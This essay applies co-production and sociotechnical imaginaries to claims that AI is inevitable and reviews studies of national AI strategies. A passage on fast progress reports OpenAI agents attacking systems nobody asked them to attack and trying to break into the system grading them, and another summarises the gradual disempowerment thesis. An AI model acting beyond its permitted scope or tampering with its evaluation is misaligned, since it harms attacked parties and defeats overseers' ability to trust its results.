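# Co-production, sociotechnical imaginaries and the politics of calling AI inevitable

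## What it means to call an AI future inevitable

An inevitability claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that some AI future will come about whatever people decide. Government ministers, company executives and some critics of AI make such claims about developments as different as the invention of machines that outperform people, the spread of those machines through workplaces and schools, and the loss of human control over society. These claims have effects because people act on what they believe about the future. A legislator who thinks a technology is unstoppable has little reason to try to restrain it, and a company that expects its rivals to build a system anyway has a reason to build it first. Science and technology studies (STS), the social-science field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another, has long been interested in claims of this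 kind. Two of its concepts, co-production and sociotechnical imaginaries, offer a way to analyse them.

Recent examples come from a government, a company and a group of researchers worried about AI. On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, told a business audience while discussing AI and jobs that "whilst change is inevitable, the consequences are not" (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a stronger claim the same month in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable". A year earlier, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described the pressure on firms and governments to replace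 people with machines and wrote that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

These speakers were talking about different things. Kendall meant jobs, and left open who would gain and who would lose. Amodei meant an invention, and in the same essay called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. Kulveit and colleagues meant the effect of competition on institutions that decline to use the invention.

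### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls an AI future inevitable may mean any of four things:

1. Engineers can build a given capability.
2. Someone will build it.
3. Societies will adopt it widely.
4. People will lose influence as a result.

Each claim depends on the one before it, and speakers often present evidence for an early claim as if it settled a later one. That evidence is not enough, because the later steps may still not happen. If a forecaster thinks each of the four steps is 90% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The table shows the cumulative probability after each step, first for this forecaster and then for one who takes the capability as already proven.

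| Step | Every step at 90% | Capability certain, the rest at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can build it | 90% | 100% |
| Someone builds it | 81% | 90% |
| Societies adopt it widely | 73% | 81% |
| People lose influence | 66% | 73% |

A forecaster would need to be about 97% sure of each step to be 90% sure of the whole sequence. A forecaster who is certain of the first two steps, 90% sure of adoption and 50% sure of the last step would be 45% sure of the whole sequence.

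Nobody has measured these probabilities, and a sceptic can misuse the calculation to make almost any prediction look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and lowering the probability of each one slightly. The figures also cover only one route to losing control. People might instead lose influence to a small group with a powerful system that the wider society never adopted. A two-in-three chance of losing control of society would be a reason for alarm, but it is well short of inevitability and leaves room for policy to make a difference.

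The steps also call for different kinds of evidence. For the first, Amodei makes an engineering argument based on a decade of "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training. For the second, he makes a political argument. He says that if one company holds back, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and that if all companies in democratic countries hold back, authoritarian states will carry on because nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement on them. He may be right, but the evidence for this would have to come from the history of treaties, the number of capable developers and the means of checking what they do, rather than from model performance.

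At hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, US senators heard the two arguments treated as one. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told them that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because developers had published the algorithms and anyone could send the software across the world. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the hearings, other industry participants also described future developments as unstoppable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. Dally's point holds for software already in circulation. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can restrain the next generation of systems, which need large numbers of advanced chips. Amodei himself proposes to slow authoritarian states by a few years by denying them those chips, which makes sense only if governments have some control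 over who builds which systems.

Adoption is different again, because it depends on millions of separate decisions by employers, schools, hospitals and households. Kendall spoke of "the changes AI inevitably brings", but also set out an ambition to make Britain the fastest-adopting country in the G7 group of large economies and a plan to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. These positions are compatible if adoption will come anyway and the government only wants it sooner, but a government that spends money to speed up adoption is still treating its pace as a matter of choice.

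In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) uses smartphones as an example of adoption that was partly reversed. For about fifteen years Americans treated phones and social media as a fact of life. Then evidence emerged of harm to teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the United States began to ban phones. The case shows that a public authority can reverse adoption in a setting it controls, but it is weaker evidence about markets. Most adults kept their phones, and a school district that bans them does not go out of business because a neighbouring district allows them. A firm that refuses a cheaper way of working may well go out of business, which is why Kulveit and colleagues put competition at the centre of their argument.

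The fourth step is the subject of the gradual disempowerment thesis, which holds that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Once AI can do that work better or more cheaply, firms and states need people less and have less reason to look after them. Losses of influence in one area then lead to losses in the others, for example when companies use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, until people can no longer regain their influence.

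Kulveit and colleagues call this a substantial risk and discuss ways of slowing or averting it, although they add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) quotes a 2025 paper in which Krook tells humanity to expect a "slow and irrevocable decline" of its autonomy. Krook is making an inevitability claim in the full sense, while Kulveit and colleagues come close to one only in places, such as the sentence about those who resist.

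### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast states that something will happen, as in "companies will build ever more powerful AI." A conditional forecast states that it will happen if some condition holds, or unless somebody acts, as in "companies will build ever more powerful AI unless states coordinate." The conditional forecast may be just as gloomy, but listeners can learn from it what would have to change.

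Speakers sometimes treat the arrival of AI as fixed but a country's influence over it as dependent on acting in time. Kanishka Narayan, whom the British government appointed AI minister in July 2026, regarded the technology as inevitable but thought that nations had a narrow window in which to shape it or be shaped by it, according to *The changing role of AI leaders as global priorities evolve* (2026), a report in the trade publication Capacity.

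Many claims that sound unconditional depend on a condition that the speaker doesn't emphasize. Amodei's remark in January 2026 that slowing AI was untenable rested on the lack of any way to enforce a slowdown. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan is only a proposal, and the agreement with authoritarian governments may never happen. But his change of position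 suggests that "untenable" had described the politics of early 2026 more than a permanent fact about the technology.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a forecast about what governments and companies can manage, while "undesirable" is a judgement about what they ought to do. That judgement would have no practical use if a pause really were impossible.

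The next day Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project with an almost entirely conditional plan. He argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without falling behind. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei puts more weight on what companies and democratic governments can do by themselves. Neither doubts that very powerful AI is possible, but they disagree about how much time safety work needs and what other states would accept.

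Defenders of inevitability claims can fairly reply that a conditional forecast is no more useful than an unconditional one if nobody can meet the condition. For example, "unless every government agrees and keeps its word" may amount to "certainly". The logic is valid, but anyone who makes this argument needs evidence about governments to show that the condition cannot be met.

### Technological determinism and its critics

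Many inevitability claims rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it. Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum counts for more. A minister who says that AI will transform work and that the government's task is to help people adjust takes a position close to the weak form, even if they would reject the label.

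One of the best-known studies of this outlook is *Autonomous Technology* (1977) by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, which examines the recurring idea that technology has slipped out of human control. Historians and sociologists in what became STS then studied how particular technologies had developed, and found that choices and conflicts had shaped them, rather than the laws determinists saw. *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), an essay in MIT Technology Review, reported that scholars in the field considered ideas of technological necessity "laughable". Its example is the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas because the electric power industry had influenced consumers' choices decades earlier.

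The refrigerator example supports a narrower conclusion than the essay draws from it. Business interests helped decide which kind of refrigerator people bought, but the example gives no reason to think that households might have gone without refrigerators. Much of the historical evidence against determinism is similar. It shows that people could choose between designs, owners or rules, but it is less clear whether they could have refused the technology altogether. For AI, the choice of design and ownership may matter a great deal, but it will do little to reassure someone who fears the technology in all its forms.

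Jedlička borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016) that helps to separate invention from adoption. Technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. People make choices at both stages, when someone invents a device and when others adopt it. Jedlička adds that those who want to walk through the door can now pay others to open it, as armed forces do when they fund research. Inventors and users then depend on each other, and building a technology becomes harder to distinguish from adopting it.

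Calling a claim determinist does not refute it. Jedlička criticizes determinist thinking but grants that it draws attention to real physical and energy limits and helps map the likely course of technical progress. Some inevitability claims also don't rest on determinism. When Amodei says that authoritarian states would carry on developing AI alone, the pressure he describes comes from rivalry between governments and has little to do with the internal logic of the technology.

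Critics also point to the interests that claims of inevitability serve. According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue that the groups with power over technology find the appearance of determinism convenient. Eisikovits notes that AI companies depend on adoption for their income. These motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is wrong, and some people who make similar claims would much prefer to be mistaken. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds a predetermined path in the narratives of rival camps: those who fear that AI could destroy humanity and want centralised control, "accelerationists" who want faster development and reject regulation, and some critical scholars who regard reform as futile.

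### How fast progress changes the dispute

AI capability has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and arguments that depend on its weakness have become less convincing. Eisikovits wrote in November 2024 that nobody had yet made the case that AI was delivering significant productivity gains to firms. By September 2026, companies across the industry were using AI to help build its successors, and Amodei identified this as the main cause of the acceleration since the summer. He recalled that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents. The OpenAI agents behind the 2026 attacks worked as a group and also tried to break into the system grading their performance.

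People therefore disagree more about the later steps than about the first. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". That is too sweeping as a claim about capability, because some developments that people once debated as possibilities have already happened. But his reasons concern money and law, so faster progress does not rebut them. He argues that emerging technologies follow profit, and that regulation changes what is profitable by rewarding some uses and punishing others.

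More capable systems make the argument harder to act on, because they give firms a stronger motive to adopt them and leave less time for the regulation that Karpf has in mind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, while employers still pay taxes and meet legal standards for human workers that have few equivalents for machines. If governments leave that difference in place, they will encourage employers to replace people, even without deciding to.

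## How co-production and sociotechnical imaginaries work

Co-production is the idea that people make knowledge and technology together with the social order that supports and uses them. For example, tax rules that favour machines over workers influence what companies build, and the machines then change the labour market from which the government collects its taxes. An analyst who studies only how society adapts to the machines, or only how politics chooses the technology, leaves out half the process.

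The French philosopher Bruno Latour introduced the term "co-production" in 1993, and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard, developed it into a broader approach. In *States of Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2004) wrote that "the ways in which we know and represent the world" are inseparable from the ways in which people choose to live in it. Clark Miller's chapter in the same book applies this to climate. Scientists and officials once treated climate as the sum of many local weather problems. Treating it as one global system gave them a reason to create global institutions, which relied on satellite data and planetary models for their authority. The planet would have warmed in any case, but the idea of climate as a global problem developed together with the institutions that had a right to manage it.

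Co-production rejects technological determinism, because laws and political institutions often exist before an invention and help shape what engineers build. It also rejects social determinism, the view that political and economic interests explain everything, with no role for the technology itself. Jasanoff objected to the popular phrase "social construction" because it gives society causal priority and encourages scholars to take "interests" or "the market" for granted, when these also have a history that needs explaining.

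Both errors are common in arguments about AI. Amodei's remark that powerful AI was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented leaves out decades of public funding, corporate investment and law. A critic who dismisses all talk of AI's capabilities as marketing makes the opposite mistake, because any account of AI's social effects has to include what the systems can do.

### The four instruments

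Jasanoff identified four common instruments of co-production: making identities, institutions, discourses and representations. When a new technology upsets familiar categories, people often restore order by deciding who or what someone is. In one of the book's cases, French patients with muscular dystrophy became partners in research on their disease as well as its subjects, which gave them a say in how clinicians worked. California created a new identity for AI companies in 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators took the measure of computing operations from engineers' scaling laws. The law in turn gives companies a reason to count their computing power, and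 it marks out those above the threshold as the ones that matter. A company that built a dangerous system with less computing power would not count as a frontier developer.

When an institution faces something new, its staff tend to reuse the methods and assumptions they already have to decide whose knowledge counts and which systems are safe. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Such a decision affects what the public will know about AI, because researchers who concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons will build tests for those dangers and learn less about discrimination. Their findings can then persuade ministers that AI is mainly a security problem.

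Discourses are the vocabularies people use to discuss a problem, often built from older ones such as those of law or medicine. *Science Fiction, Technology, Technoscience, Innovation* (Walton, 2022) quotes a passage in which Jasanoff describes how apocalyptic talk about genetic engineering gave way to the language of expert risk assessment. Governments were adopting rules at the time to help bring the technology to market, and companies could accept a risk that experts could assess.

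The most important term in AI may be the name of the field itself. In a chapter of *Negotiating the future of AI* written with Christian Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer, Richter (2026) explains that "artificial intelligence" began as the name of a research field in the 1950s and became an umbrella term. It covers both programs that follow fixed rules, for example to score loan applicants, and systems that learn their own rules from data. A minister can therefore present the purchase of routine office software and the development of the most advanced models as parts of the same national project, and a critic can use the failures of one to cast doubt on the other.

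A representation is a picture, number or model that stands for something in the world. John Carson's chapter in *States of Knowledge* compares how France and the United States measured intelligence in the early twentieth century. Americans adopted standardised, privately run tests as an objective way to sort citizens. The French relied on performance in a state-run school system, and Carson traces the difference to the two countries' ideas of equality.

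AI developers have their own tests, called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. They publish the scores as evidence of progress, and the progress is real. But somebody chose the tasks, and a mathematics problem is easier to score than a political judgement. Once investors and officials treat rising scores as a measure of how near the predicted future is, developers have a reason to improve whatever the benchmarks measure.

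### Two definitions of an imaginary

Co-production can describe any mixture of knowledge and social order, including very old ones. The sociotechnical imaginary is a narrower concept about the future. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 in *Containing the Atom*, a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" expressed in the "design and fulfillment of nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects". They also linked imaginaries to active uses of state power, such as setting priorities and allocating funds.

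Six years later, Jasanoff and Kim widened the concept in *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a book of case studies. In her introduction, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared idea of how people should live together. Those who hold them expect science and technology to make that way of life possible, and expect that way of life to support further advances.

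Under the 2009 definition, a company's picture of the future would count as a sociotechnical imaginary only as part of a national project. The 2015 definition allows corporations, social movements and professional societies to have imaginaries of their own, and scholars who apply the term to AI companies depend on this broader definition. But it is also stricter in requiring that institutions have stabilised the vision, that people perform it in public, and that they regard the future it describes as desirable.

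An inevitability claim is therefore not an imaginary, because it does not include a judgment about whether the future is good. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that they want to prevent, so their thesis does not fit the 2015 definition, however many people believe it. But an inevitability claim can help promote an imaginary. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, the research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling that preceded the 2009 article, described imaginaries as both "descriptive of attainable futures" and prescriptive of the futures that people ought to attain. Someone who calls a future they want inevitable presents the prescription as if it were only a description. Listeners who dislike that future may then argue about whether the forecast is accurate and never discuss whether the goal is good.

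### From vanguard vision to imaginary

Imaginaries often begin with a few people. Stephen Hilgartner, an STS scholar at Cornell University, uses the term vanguard vision for a future that a small group close to a technology promotes before wider society has taken it up. An essay by the head of an AI company is a good example. It would contribute to an imaginary if ministries wrote its goals into their budgets and people who had never read it came to take the future it describes for granted.

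A vision also differs from what sociologists call an expectation, a more specific claim about what a technology will do, often made to attract money or partners. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of research on imaginaries, illustrates this with "Industry 4.0", a German programme for digital manufacturing. Trade associations told firms it would make their factories more efficient, which was an expectation. The imaginary was a broader picture of Germany's industrial future and social progress.

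Jasanoff describes four stages in the life of an imaginary: origin, embedding, resistance and extension. Matthew Paskins recounts an example of the first two in *Jasanoff, Sheila and Sang-Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), a review for the British Society for Literature and Science. Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician, had a personal vision for South Africa based on mining, agriculture and the physical separation of people by race. His vision grew into a collective imaginary and provided the infrastructure of the twentieth-century racist state.

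During embedding, supporters attach a vision to things that will outlast their enthusiasm, such as buildings, regulations and habits. Companies can do some of this, as IBM and Cisco did when they promoted the "smart city" through a story in which cities were in crisis and technology would save them. Officials do the rest through ordinary administration, when they fund research, hold consultations and write rules that assume a particular future. A training programme like the one Kendall planned for British workers would help embed a vision of an AI economy, because colleges and employers would organise courses and jobs around it.

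Opponents can resist by protesting or by offering a different future. Hendriks and colleagues cite a study of energy policy in which supporters of coal promised secure supplies and economic development. Their opponents answered with a vision of a democratic energy system free of pollution and human rights abuses.

In the last stage, people carry an imaginary to new places, where they usually change it. Britain, Portugal and Singapore all adopted an innovation model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Britain confined it to Cambridge University, Portugal built a national network to catch up with richer countries, and Singapore used it to form global alliances to make up for its small size.

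The stages do not always occur in order, and many visions never complete them. In Sweden, technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air won support from technical experts and some policymakers but gained little hold on the wider public. Some researchers want to add a stage for decline, since an imaginary can lose its appeal and still leave behind roads, plants and debts.

### Can a claim of co-production be false?

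Co-production probably cannot be proved wrong as a general proposition, because a scholar who found no link between knowledge and social order in some case could always look harder. Jasanoff calls it an idiom, meaning a way of interpreting complex events, and writes that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". She does not claim that it predicts change, only that it can help people imagine how change might come about. It makes most sense as advice about where to look, and that advice can be judged by whether people who follow it find things that others have missed.

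Edward Sudall takes a harsher view of this tradition in *Constructive Critique* (2022), complaining that when its writers are mistaken, they can adjust their assumptions until they turn out to be right, or protest that their critics read them too literally. The complaint has force against the general proposition but is weaker against the case studies, many of which contain claims that evidence could overturn. For instance, Charis Thompson argues that the African elephant went from "endangered" to "manageable" as African countries developed a shared identity and position in international negotiations, and that elephant biology did not settle the matter. She would be wrong if population counts alone explained the timing, or if the change had come before African governments found a common position.

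Researchers could test the Californian category in the same way. The law would have changed the technology if companies redesigned models to stay just below 10²⁶ operations. If they instead trained the same models on the same schedule and filed more paperwork, the law would have given the industry a label without affecting what it built. A scholar could stretch the term co-production to cover both outcomes, but only the first would matter much to someone deciding whether to pass such a law.

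Jasanoff raises this difficulty herself, asking how the approach can avoid a "mind-numbing holism" in which everything influences everything else. She cites the biologist Richard Lewontin, who observed that a person can move a flower without disturbing a star, because gravity weakens with distance. Social influences also vary in strength, and an account of AI is useful only if it identifies those strong enough to change an outcome.

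### Explaining an outcome or describing it twice

Another problem is that scholars often use imaginaries to explain why something happened. In their proposal, Jasanoff and colleagues wrote that imaginaries can shape the design of technology and direct public spending. But researchers commonly identify an imaginary from policy documents and government spending. If they then use the imaginary to explain that spending, their explanation is circular, because the spending was part of their evidence for the imaginary.

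The 2015 definition makes this mistake easier. Under it, a vision counts as an imaginary only after institutions have stabilised it, so the imaginary cannot explain why those institutions adopted the vision, and can at most explain what they did afterwards. Hilgartner's concept helps because a vanguard vision exists before anyone knows the outcome, so researchers can compare visions that spread with those that failed.

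A scandal in South Korea shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of an imaginary. In 2005 the celebrated scientist Hwang Woo-Suk turned out to have fabricated results in his work on cloned human embryos and stem cells. In a later poll, nearly 70% of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the technology to produce such embryos. Jasanoff and colleagues argued that Koreans saw the affair through a national aspiration to protect "Korean" technology from foreign competitors. That is plausible, but the poll figure doesn't distinguish this explanation from others, since some respondents may have been hoping for a cure and others may have doubted the accusations.

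In the BSLS review, Paskins criticises *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for paying little attention to how visions reach people. One chapter mentions that Rwandan schoolchildren celebrated the opening of a public computer centre with a song and a comic sketch about how computers would transform their lives, but does not discuss what they performed. Without such details, it is difficult to know whether the audience adopted the government's vision or only watched the performance. Paskins also finds it unclear whether imaginaries are opinions that people can drop or limits on what people can imagine at all. If they are such limits, opponents of an AI policy may share its assumptions without noticing.

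The term has spread despite these problems. Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited its founding texts, and selected 306 articles that made substantial use of it. The articles appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which published only one. Energy was the most common subject, but researchers also wrote about the imaginaries of egg donation, driverless cars, deserts and islands. They extended the concept from nations to cities, companies and local communities. Some preferred related terms such as "technovisions", though it is unclear whether these differ in meaning.

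Hendriks and colleagues mostly welcome this growth. They credit geographers, for example, with showing how land and physical conditions affect the futures that people imagine. But they warn that scholars can keep applying the concept without adding to it, and so cut it off from the theory behind it. Fewer than ten of the articles examined historical imaginaries, which makes it hard to learn why some last and others fade. The reviewers also ask for research on why optimistic visions of technology persist and how they affect policy, instead of more studies showing that such visions exist. This suggests that the field has been better at describing imaginaries than at using them to explain anything. The articles also predate ChatGPT's release in 2022, so they offer little guidance on how well the concept works for the current AI boom.

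### Evidence that an imaginary made a difference

Richter complains that researchers measure imaginaries vaguely and inconsistently. The thesis suggests recording who promotes an imaginary, which aspect of AI it concerns, why they call it desirable, when and where they expect it to come about, how certain they say it is, and whom it would affect. Recording certainty would be especially useful for studying inevitability claims, since it would show whether speakers claim more certainty when they need money or face opposition.

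Even with better records, it would still be unclear whether a vision caused a decision. Suppose a government pays for a domestic AI model instead of buying access to a foreign one, and ministers justify the decision with a vision of national independence. The vision may have influenced the ministers, or they may have used it to present a decision they made for other reasons. The table shows what a researcher might expect to find in each case.

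| Evidence | The vision influenced the decision | The vision only helped to present it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Officials use the vision in their planning before they decide | Ministers first mention it after committing the money |
| Cost | The government keeps its plan when a cheaper foreign model appears | The government switches to the cheaper model |
| Internal papers | Officials reject workable options because they do not fit the vision | Officials argue about price, lobbying or votes |
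| Other countries | Governments in a similar position but with different visions choose differently | They make the same choice whatever their visions |

Jasanoff and Kim's study of nuclear power compared countries with different visions. The weakness of such comparisons is that the countries always differ in other ways too.

Speeches are the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the vision mattered. If ministers were certain to give stirring speeches when it did and 90% likely to give them when it did not, hearing the speeches should raise the observer's estimate only to about 53%. An internal paper that rejects a cheaper model purely because it is foreign would be far more informative. If such a paper had a 40% chance of turning up when the vision mattered and a 5% chance otherwise, finding it would raise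 the estimate from 50% to about 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large collection of similar speeches can add very little.

A defender of the concept could object that the table separates visions from interests too sharply. Officials may reject a foreign model on grounds of national security, but they first had to learn to see foreign software as a threat, and they may have learned this through an imaginary. Jasanoff's point that interests have a history supports this objection, but the objection needs its own evidence, such as documents showing that officials once regarded the same software as harmless and changed their minds as the vision spread. If scholars attribute every interest to an imaginary without such evidence, no finding could show that an imaginary made no difference.

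Studies of AI policy could improve on most earlier studies because many visions of AI are recent and their supporters have published them with dates attached. A researcher could write down now what a particular imaginary should lead a government to fund, forbid or ignore over the next five years, and what cost and rivalry alone would lead it to do, then later compare both predictions with what happened.

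## How national AI strategies turn a forecast into a commitment

In a national AI strategy, a government describes the future it expects AI to bring and lists what it will fund, regulate or promote in response. Dozens of governments have published one since 2017. Because the forecast and the plans appear in the same text, these strategies are convenient for studying how forecasts turn into plans.

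Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, read 14 such documents, five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. They included any official AI strategy that contained policy measures and was published by a government in office between 2016 and 2020, and added a 2021 announcement by the new Biden administration. The documents vary in kind. China's 2017 development plan is a formal government programme, while the French material includes a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and a report by an expert group. One of the American documents summarises a White House summit on AI and industry.

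They first read everything without regard to country and noted recurring themes. They grouped these into four building blocks (AI's inevitability, its necessity, uncertainty about its effects, and leadership) and then worked out how the blocks combine into a story. The method is interpretive. The evidence is quoted passages, without counts of how often each theme appears, so readers have to judge whether the quotations are typical.

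### The story four governments told

National AI strategies begin by presenting AI as a historic event. Some officials described a break with the past. In remarks printed in the summit report, Donald Trump said the country was "on the verge of new technological revolutions". Others presented AI as the latest in a line of national triumphs. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, spoke of American oil and American medicine before turning to machine learning. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both versions portray technology as the active force and people as reacting to it.

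The strategies then use competition to argue that AI is necessary. The US Department of Defense warned that failing to adopt it would leave the armed forces with obsolete systems, weaken alliances and lower the standard of living. Germany's high-technology strategy stated more bluntly that "the fast beat the slow". Such passages present AI as something a country needs just to keep the prosperity and security it already has, which makes refusing it look reckless.

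Officials were much less certain about what AI would do to society. China's planners hoped it would ease the strains of an ageing population, while German officials expected structural changes in the labour market that somebody would have to manage. This uncertainty gives leaders a role. Macron, for example, told his audience they could count on him to build the renaissance Europe needed.

In the last step, governments back a national path with money and rules, and the four countries' paths differed widely. Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" for its manufacturers and tied it to constitutional values such as self-determination. France promised a humanist AI that would detect diseases early and clean up urban transport. The Trump administration proposed to remove barriers for American companies and workers. China's planners wanted systems that could track changes in the public's mood and help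 maintain social stability. Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that governments told almost the same story about why they had to act on AI, then used it to justify very different societies.

Their label "inevitable" fits some of the quotations better than others. When the Pentagon warns about failing to adopt AI, it assumes that a country could fail to adopt it. The warning is a conditional forecast, and an opponent could answer it by showing that the consequences of refusing would be less serious than the Pentagon thinks. Macron's remark that the revolution "is happening today" leaves much less to argue about. The documents contain both kinds of claim, and much of their persuasive force comes from the conditional kind.

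### Unstoppable and steerable at once

In the strategies, governments first describe AI as a historical force that sweeps over societies, then promise that national leaders will shape it. If AI is such a force, it is hard to see what a president could do about it. Bareis and Katzenbach call the promise a "somewhat inconsistent departure" from the determinism of the opening.

The two halves are consistent if they concern different things, as they did when Kendall called change inevitable but its consequences open. It is harder to say who decides what counts as settled and what stays open. The strategies mostly treat widespread adoption as settled and the choice of sectors, safeguards and funding as open. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the legal scholar Julia Powles, who complained that the goal is always to fix AI systems and "never to use a different system or no system at all".

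Presenting AI as partly unstoppable and partly steerable suits leaders, who can use the first claim to explain why a decision is urgent and the second to take credit for it. An unpopular measure is also easier to defend when the alternative is presented as mass unemployment or defeat by a rival. Bareis and Katzenbach see this as a source of legitimation, which is how people come to accept power or decisions as rightful. The strategies they studied cannot show whether anyone was persuaded, or whether officials wrote them for that purpose.

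### What larger samples add

A later and much broader study, *Strategically constructed narratives on artificial intelligence* (Guenduez and Mettler, 2023), examined the AI policies of 33 countries. It combined close reading with structural topic modelling, a statistical technique that finds groups of words which tend to occur together and estimates how prominent each group is in different countries and years. The study found six common narratives, whose prominence varied between countries and over time. The rhetoric either played down the risks of AI or exalted its opportunities. Governments cast themselves as enabler, leader, regulator and user. These roles can conflict, since a ministry that relies on AI for its own work has a stake in how strictly the state regulates AI.

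*Policy and Regulation Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*, by Richet, Dutot and colleagues, used an even larger sample of 936 policies from 70 countries and regions, and sorted governments into three broad strategic orientations. Samples of this size make it easier to find patterns across countries, but they are less useful for distinguishing claims that AI is inevitable from conditional claims, because a minister may use the words "AI", "revolution" and "must" in either.

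In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 strategies from 21 European countries, a total of 1,068 pages published between September 2017 and February 2020. Over six months, one of the researchers also sat on three national committees that were drafting strategies, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had helped write some.

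Bucher and colleagues found three emotional narratives in the strategies. The first attaches values such as fairness and human dignity to AI, so that developing "good" AI becomes a moral project. The second makes AI feel familiar and national. The Czech strategy, for instance, reminds readers that the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in 1920. The third combines fear with hope to create urgency, then assigns people tasks. Belgium's strategy promises that AI will leave people more time for family and creativity, and almost immediately warns that the country may fall behind. They call the combined effect "normative entrainment", in which readers' feelings and ideas come to align with the document's goals.

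The researchers checked their reading with software that scores the emotional tone of sentences. Most sentences were neutral or positive, with a smaller share of negative ones in most documents. Iceland's strategy had its warnings near the beginning, Germany's became more emotional towards the end, and Belgium's and Austria's alternated between worry and reassurance throughout. These scores are weak evidence about feelings, because the software can rate a dry sentence about cyber threats as negative even if it frightens nobody. The researchers also say that they did not measure readers' reactions.

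In interviews, the drafters described strategies as a way to legitimise later action by presenting AI as both inevitable and guided by values. One adviser said the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled a country whose president had imposed a rhetoric of fear about missing the fourth industrial revolution. These accounts support Bareis and Katzenbach's view that some officials chose the language for its political effect, which the texts alone could not settle. But they come from very few people. The two projects also drew on the same Norwegian research grant, and Bucher and colleagues knew the earlier findings, so the agreement between the projects is weaker evidence than a wholly independent result would be.

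### From option to necessity

To explain how such language could bind a government, Bareis and Katzenbach borrow a sequence that Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described in 1998. A technology starts as an option, something that engineers might be able to do. Its supporters turn the option into a promise when they tell funders what it will achieve. Once others plan around the promise, it becomes a requirement, with deadlines and targets. Finally, it becomes a necessity that technologists have to work on and others have to support. The technology can move through the whole sequence without new evidence that it will work, because each step depends on more people making plans around it.

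Government money can then produce lock-in, in which past spending, rules and habits make a chosen course hard to leave. Suppose a government plans a computing centre that will cost €4 billion but be worth only €3 billion to the country. If officials knew this at the start, they would refuse to build it. But suppose they begin because of an optimistic forecast, and discover the true value after spending €2 billion that they cannot recover. Finishing costs another €2 billion and gives the country €3 billion of value, so they should now carry on, even though the project as a whole loses €1 billion.

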